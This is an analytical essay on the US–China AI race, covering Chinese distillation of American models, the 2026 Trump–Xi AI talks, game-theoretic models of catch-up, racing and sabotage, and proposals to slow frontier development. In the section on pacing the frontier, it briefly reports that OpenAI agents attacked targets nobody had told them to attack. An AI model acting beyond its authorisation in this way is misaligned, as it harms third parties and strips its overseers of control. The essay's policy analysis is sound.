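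ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has gone furthest in refusing to copy. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow its progress, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. He repeated the policy to the company's AI research team in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). By August, several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation had better models than ByteDance, which Anthropic had not accused.

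ByteDance's ban on distillation could be a way to protect TikTok, since the company has a lot to lose by angering Washington. The Chinese commentator 胡说成理 (2026), in *反蒸馏* ("Against Distillation"), doubts this. The ban also covers open Chinese models, which ByteDance could distil without risking American punishment, and ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, has denied acting under outside pressure. Some people in the Chinese industry dismiss the policy as self-promotion. Others think a developer has to avoid distillation to understand its models well enough to overtake anyone.

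Zhang seems to agree with the second group. Stenlund (2026) writes in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* ("China has become dependent on copying American AI models") that, according to Chinese media, Zhang has warned that distillation can bring companies close to the frontier but won't necessarily take them past it. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024. A company that copies the results gets much of the benefit but less practice at finding new abilities itself.

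Dependence also gives the leader some control over the follower. Stenlund reports an estimate that the gap between Chinese and American models could nearly double without distillation. By October, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the collection of its models' answers by 90–99%, though the effect might not last. If collection fell that much across the industry, most Chinese developers would face the disadvantage that ByteDance already faces.

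### What China's leaders believe about superintelligence

Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. They include Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Transformer reports that both think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. An official who shared their view would worry less about American chatbots, and might expect China's strength in robotics to matter more.

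But people who doubt language models may still take AGI seriously. In 2023 Zhu proposed to China's national political advisory body that the country pursue AGI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The proposal shows that an eminent sceptic of the American approach could still want a national effort, though not that the leadership agreed.

Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts see the strategic importance of AI as clearly as American ones do. That is a sensible precaution for a government making plans, but they cite no Chinese source for it. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, says Chinese discussion contains little of the American idea that one laboratory will reach AGI and begin a new era for humanity.

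Chinese military writing is more suspicious of the United States. As noted earlier, Chinese analysts have treated Google DeepMind's work as part of American state power. A government that takes this view may see a private company's breakthrough as a military one. Chinese military theorists also write about winning wars by paralysing the networks and command systems that coordinate an enemy's forces. Data centres would be an obvious target once an army depended on them. However, this is advice about how to fight a war, and does not imply that China would start one to slow American AI.

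In February 2024 American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, communications, transport and water companies, and in some cases had stayed there for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict. China denied the allegations. If the agencies are right, China could probably interfere with the power supply to some American data centres, although nobody has shown that it gained this access with AI in mind.

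In public, Chinese officials describe the dispute mostly in commercial terms. After American agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026, the Commerce Ministry defended the practice. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese AI companies. The spokesperson complained of unfair competition and did not describe American AI as a threat to China's survival.

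According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and Chinese commentators mostly agreed that further restrictions would only make China more self-sufficient. This confidence resembles the quiet confidence Hsu described, though state media would probably sound confident whatever officials thought in private.

### How much public statements reveal

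Governments use plans to instruct local officials and companies, so a plan meant to deceive foreigners would also mislead the people who have to carry it out. This makes China's interest in AI adoption credible, but it doesn't rule out a secret programme with other aims.

A government's silence about sabotage is almost no evidence of whether it plans any. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing has plans to sabotage American AI if the gap grows. If a government with such plans would stay silent about sabotage 95% of the time, and one without them 99% of the time, silence would lower the analyst's estimate only to 29%.

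A state's actions can reveal more than its statements. Transformer notes that China has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led effort to build AGI. Suppose the analyst also sees a 30% chance that China's leaders are determined to reach superintelligence first. If there is a 60% chance that such leaders would have centralised computing by now, and only a 5% chance that other leaders would have, the estimate should fall to about 15%. But 60% may be too high, because the United States has not centralised its computing either, even though Biden administration officials worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If the chance were 20% instead of 60%, the estimate would fall only to 27%.

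Outsiders can also credit a state with ambitions it doesn't have. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

American speeches could help persuade Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as something like electricity to fear it as a weapon. In the summer of 2025 the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

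### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

China might not need to copy the United States or attack it if the two governments could agree to limit their AI. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

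Xi's and Trump's public positions on AI remained far apart. In Washington, Xi said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read as continued opposition to new limits. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

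At the September summit, both governments made written commitments to regular talks and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The outcome of the November meeting is less clear. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official summary mentions only a general appeal by Xi to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

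| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | In writing, as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | In writing, as an "AI Dialogue" |
| Channel for AI incidents | In writing | In writing |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | In writing, as something both sides agreed to | Not in the written list |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | Not in the summary of the Shenzhen meeting |

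Even the written commitments are vague. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Chinese list of September's results contains no limits on training AI and no promise to refrain from theft or sabotage.

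The talks also provide little evidence of whether Xi expects superintelligence. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed it and were both very interested, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he did not define it. Bessent said after the same meeting that American labs needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

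### Russia and the states that can't keep up

A country needs chips, engineers and money to follow the leader as closely as China does. Russia has far less of all three and little chance of winning the race. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and added that nobody should have a monopoly on it. That view is close to the belief that could make a lagging state consider attacking the leader.

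Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country like Russia might be especially dangerous. It would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. It could protect itself by stealing the leader's best models, or by disrupting the leader's work so that nobody had superintelligence. If better security ruled out both, outright war might look like its only option.

Hendrycks and Khoja give no evidence that Russian leaders think this way, and they leave out a third possibility, borrowing from China. The Russian bank T-Bank has already built Russian-language models on top of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Borrowing would let Russia keep up with ordinary military and commercial uses of AI without stealing anything from the United States, but it wouldn't protect Russia if the United States gained a decisive advantage over China as well.

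Borrowing from China could even make sabotage more attractive to Russia. In the threshold model described earlier, a follower turns to sabotage at a much lower level of danger if attacking the leader wouldn't cost it any chance to copy. Russia could damage American data centres and go on downloading Chinese models. It might still lose indirectly, because Chinese developers would have less American work to copy and their models might improve more slowly.

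Russia has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads for its armed forces. If Fearon is right that AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence, those warheads will keep Russia independent even if it falls far behind. To choose war with the United States, its leaders would have to believe both that their arsenal was about to become useless and that they could still survive the war.

### States that rely on an ally or on open models

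Most countries will never train a frontier model or seriously consider attacking one. Allies such as Japan and Britain can buy access to American models, and they have less reason than Russia to fear that the United States will use its lead to subjugate them. Other countries are turning to China. Asia Times reports that China signed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

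Open models make these countries less dependent on either superpower. A foreign company can cut off a subscription overnight, but a government that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it even after a quarrel with the developer. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, however, a country that relied on them would have to find a new supplier or keep using an increasingly outdated model.

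## How following affects the stability of the race

A rival that expects to catch up can wait, so following makes it less likely to attack. But with a rival only months behind, the leader has less time to stop and check that its AI is safe, more reason to hide what it is doing, and perhaps a reason to strike first.

Opponents of American AI safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called this argument "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk. How soon China would pull ahead depends only partly on how far behind it is.

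### Catch-up time

The leader can usually stop for longer than the follower's calendar lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains why with a model in which the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has a lot to copy at first and gains quickly. As it gets closer it has less to copy, and near the end it has to rely on its own research. If that research goes at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is

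T* = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9, a follower with a six-month lag needs 12 months to draw level.

The paper's main version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also starts with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Together they imply that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, though nobody has measured the real share. The leader has much less time if the follower keeps the same lag but copies less:

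| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Speed of its own research, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 100% | 4.4 months |

A leader that slows down will eventually lose its lead if it advances more slowly than the follower's own research. The leader could slow to about 13% of full speed and stay ahead if the follower copied as much as in the top row, but only to 71% if the follower kept pace without copying anything.

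### What the leader could do with the time

The same paper estimates how much a pause could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In its scenario, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a follower races too, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80%. If the leader stops for 12 months to do safety research, that chance falls to 29%.

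These figures are assumptions or results calculated from them, not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under that assumption. Without it, the chance is 79%, because the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader has finished.

Caution can increase the risk of catastrophe if it comes too late. In the scenario, a cap on the leader's monthly risk raised the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slowed the leader mostly near the end, when the follower could catch up and add a second, less careful programme at the most dangerous stage. A leader that has a close follower and wants to slow down would do better to start early.

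### When neither country wants to rush

Abraham and colleagues look at whether the rewards of coming first would make both countries rush. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, that both see the same risks and rewards, and that if either rushes, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Let x be the chance that a country going at normal speed beats one that rushes. Each country then does best by rushing, whatever the other does, if

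(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A is the payoff from coming first and B the payoff from coming second. Suppose that A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If the country in second place gets 40, rushing alone gains a country 12, which is more than the cost. Both countries rush, although both would be better off if neither did. If second place is worth 60, the gain is only 8, and neither has a reason to rush as long as it trusts the other not to.

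If a country can do well by following, both it and its rival have less need to hurry. If coming second were better than coming first, both countries would go slowly whatever each expected the other to do. Abraham and colleagues consider such a second-mover advantage plausible but leave it for future work.

When the race is modelled over many years, caution gets harder as AGI approaches. With the earlier numbers, which gave a gain of 12 and a loss of 10, going slowly would have to yield only about 0.2 a year more than rushing if the chance of AGI each year were 10%, but 2 more if it were 50%.

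### Progress that a rival cannot see

Following also works better as a restraint if each side knows what the other has. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. AI can advance at a speed of at most 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed, g. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

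The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing would be:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because each would gain by racing.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is higher still, constant racing is no longer stable, because even a firm facing a reckless rival gains by slowing down for a while.

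In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had kept racing. The difference is small, but it is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects that its rival won't slow down too.

In the model's cautious outcome, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both continue at a safe pace. Stability therefore comes from ending the lead, which a government might not want to give up. Most American plans for slowing down try to preserve the lead.

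Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that neither firm can see the other's latest AI until its release. In the middle range of danger, the firms now stay cautious only if the delay before release is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm build up a lead in secret before its rival responds. Security measures could also let a firm do this if they hide how capable a model is. A leader can avoid this by guarding its methods while letting outsiders test its unreleased models and publish the results.

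### Why an agreement weakens with time

A treaty could pause both countries at once, but *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that it would get harder to enforce even if nobody cheated, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In the model, it doubles every six months. A follower that started a secret programme on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. One that started after a year would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7.

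Inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In the paper's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a treaty that both sides keep, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the treaty. But as the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, inspections must become more intensive, which makes them more expensive. After 18.9 months they cost more than either country gains from the treaty. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the treaty to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the treaty from starting.

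A treaty also could not start at the normal cost of monitoring if the follower had as much computing power as the leader. Closer rivals would gain more from an agreement that both kept, but they would have less time to discover a violation. The payoffs are invented, so the trend matters more than the exact dates.

### The leader's own reasons to attack

In all three models, a country can change only its own speed, but a real leader could also try to slow its rival. A close follower threatens the leader's hope of a monopoly on AGI, and Burdette and Demelash found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve such a monopoly than to prevent one.

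The commitment problem applies to the leader too. If the follower is closing the gap, the leader's advantage is temporary, and the follower cannot guarantee how it will behave once it catches up or pulls ahead. The leader also has less to lose by sabotaging its rival, because it copies little from it. It may also have better tools for cyberattacks.

A leader might even attack in the name of safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 57% even if the leader keeps its usual spending on safety and chooses the steady pace that best balances risk against delay. The follower accounts for 33 of those percentage points and the leader for 24. A government that believed these figures might decide that its own restraint was pointless unless it also stopped its rival.

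Speeding up is usually safer for a leader than attacking, because an attack on a nuclear power would endanger the leader's still favourable position. Mazarr recommends that the United States keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, partly to avoid fears that could lead to "desperate actions" in its own defence. The temptation to attack is probably greatest when the leader sees its advantage disappearing and doubts that it can move faster.

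The follower may anticipate this and try to get through the last few months of catching up as quickly and secretly as possible. The leader would then have less warning and more reason to fear what its rival was hiding.

### The case for closing access

Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that distillation keeps Chinese laboratories "right on our heels" and makes up for their shortage of computing power. He also called it freeloading (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid giving it away. In July 2026 the company urged tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but its argument could still be right.

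The best version of the case is about safety rather than victory. A leader whose rival is far behind can delay a release, investigate a strange result or stop a training run without losing its position. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the benefit of several measures:

| Measure | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
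| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 18% |

Better security and less distillation correspond roughly to the last row, and chip controls to the two rows above it. The gains are modest, and most of them depend on the leader using the extra months to pause. If the leader halved diffusion but still paused for only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 25%.

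A wider lead might also make the leader less likely to attack, since it would be less afraid of losing its position. And a follower that knew it was far behind might be more willing to negotiate limits on both countries.

### The case for leaving some access open

In the threshold model described earlier, a follower with less to copy turns to sabotage sooner. Measures that gave the leader three more months for caution might therefore also make an attack more likely.

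Cutting the follower off would give the leader more time at first, but it also pushes the follower to become self-sufficient, and a self-sufficient follower would no longer slow down when the leader did. If the follower eventually got back to six months behind without copying, its catch-up time would be six months instead of 12.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Controls can influence that reaction by showing China what the leader believes. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks assume that whoever reaches something like AGI will win and use it for strategic gain. Controls based on that assumption could alarm Chinese officials just as American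 speeches about dominance do.

The case for leaving the follower some access has weaknesses too. The leader would have to accept a smaller lead and trust the follower to stay patient after catching up. Access that keeps a follower calm today also helps it automate its own research sooner. Leaving some access open makes most sense for products that are useful to an economy but reveal little about how to build the next model.

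### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Knowing how much the follower copies would not be enough to settle the argument. If copying provides most of its progress, closing access will slow it down a lot, but will also take away a lot that it would rather not lose. Other evidence would be more useful:

| What to watch | Favours closing access | Favours leaving some open |
|---|---|---|
| The follower's lag over several years | Grows and stays large | Grows, then shrinks as its own research improves |
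| What the leader does with a longer lead | Delays risky training and does more safety research | Develops AI as fast as before |
| How the follower's officials describe the lead | As unfair competition | As a threat to the country's survival |
| What the follower's hackers look for | Models and research | Ways to disrupt data centres |

China's public complaints are still mostly about unfair competition, which suggests that the controls have not yet made it desperate. The tighter chip rules of November 2026 will provide some evidence about the lag. It will take longer to find out whether they made China more self-sufficient, and by then Washington may be unable to reverse that.

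### Promising restraint

A leader could widen its lead and still try to persuade the follower not to fear it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war.

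The two kinds of proposed measure are costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees." Costly signals attach a penalty to breaking a promise or show that the government is willing to make sacrifices for peace. For example, a president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge could damage the country's reputation. Foreclosure guarantees would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it. Less ambitious steps include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and changing the rules on who in government may use the models.

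The main objection is the commitment problem again, because even a large penalty agreed today may look small to a much more powerful country later. Washington could, for example, deposit $300 billion with neutral countries, which would keep the money if the United States broke its word. That is about 1% of the American economy now, but would be only 0.1% if AI made the economy ten times larger. An election could also change the government's intentions, or power could make its leaders more ambitious. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

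Following makes these problems easier to manage. Patell and Guest point out that a rival which expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. A promise that has to last two years is easier to believe than one that has to last forever. If the leader closes off access and adds several years to the follower's wait, the leader's promise of restraint has to last that much longer.

### Surviving an attack instead of preventing progress

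Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. These preparations would discourage the follower from attacking. They would also give the leader less reason to strike first, because it could cope with a rival's AGI.

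The follower may not see the leader's protected data centres and counters to its rival's weapons as defensive, because they would make the leader harder to stop if it did try to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja treat fortified data centres as a warning sign for that reason. This would matter less if the follower made its own AI industry and nuclear forces resilient at the same time, since neither state could then gain much by attacking. But resilience against a rival does little to prevent an accident with the leader's own AI.

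### Mutual assurance

Besides the promises and resilience described earlier, Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", calls for better intelligence about what rivals are doing and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards because it keeps both sides ready to strike first. Nuclear peace rested on each side's certainty that it could retaliate after an attack, so striking first brought no advantage.

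Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The promises would be a starting point for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who want to use AI to make biological weapons. Each government would learn from intelligence whether it had reason to worry.

The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that AI will advance gradually and unevenly. If one country's research suddenly accelerated, its rival might break a promise of restraint when the promise mattered most. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change both sides' behaviour, but thinks leaders would see that no such threshold was near. The proposal also requires each country to avoid falling far behind, which is difficult for China if the United States is trying to keep it far behind.

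### Sharing the benefits

The leader could also make second place more attractive, perhaps by offering new medicines, cheap access to its models or a share of the income from AI. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, raising the value of second place from 40 to 60 removed the reason to rush.

A leader that promises to share the benefits of AI later could break that promise once it is stronger, as any rising state could. Sharing now is more convincing, but some of what the leader shares will help the follower compete. Money also matters less to a government that fears for its independence. Shared benefits are therefore more likely to persuade a follower that is fairly relaxed than one that is considering an attack.

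### Pacing the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that the leading companies deliberately slow the improvement of their models. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. The plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
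2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, and that American companies could gain that time without stopping completely or losing the country's lead. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable but proposed a legal speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely.

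An obvious objection to the leader slowing down is that the follower would not. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this objection in its headline. How much a slowdown would help China depends on how much China copies. In the scenario where diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress, the leader could slow down a great deal and still finish first. *America First* similarly suggests that slowing American laboratories might slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. If China can now keep pace on its own, the leader has far less room to slow down.

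Beijing raised a different objection, calling Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026). Amodei had also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. A leader that slows down while blocking its rival's supplies can look to the follower as if it is trying to make its advantage permanent. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, but China has little reason to accept a slower race in which it must stay behind.

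In the United States, Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company currently in the lead. Outside evaluators and legislation would answer part of that criticism. If the evaluators also published their findings on unreleased models, Beijing would have some evidence of whether American companies had really slowed down, which could ease the follower's doubts.
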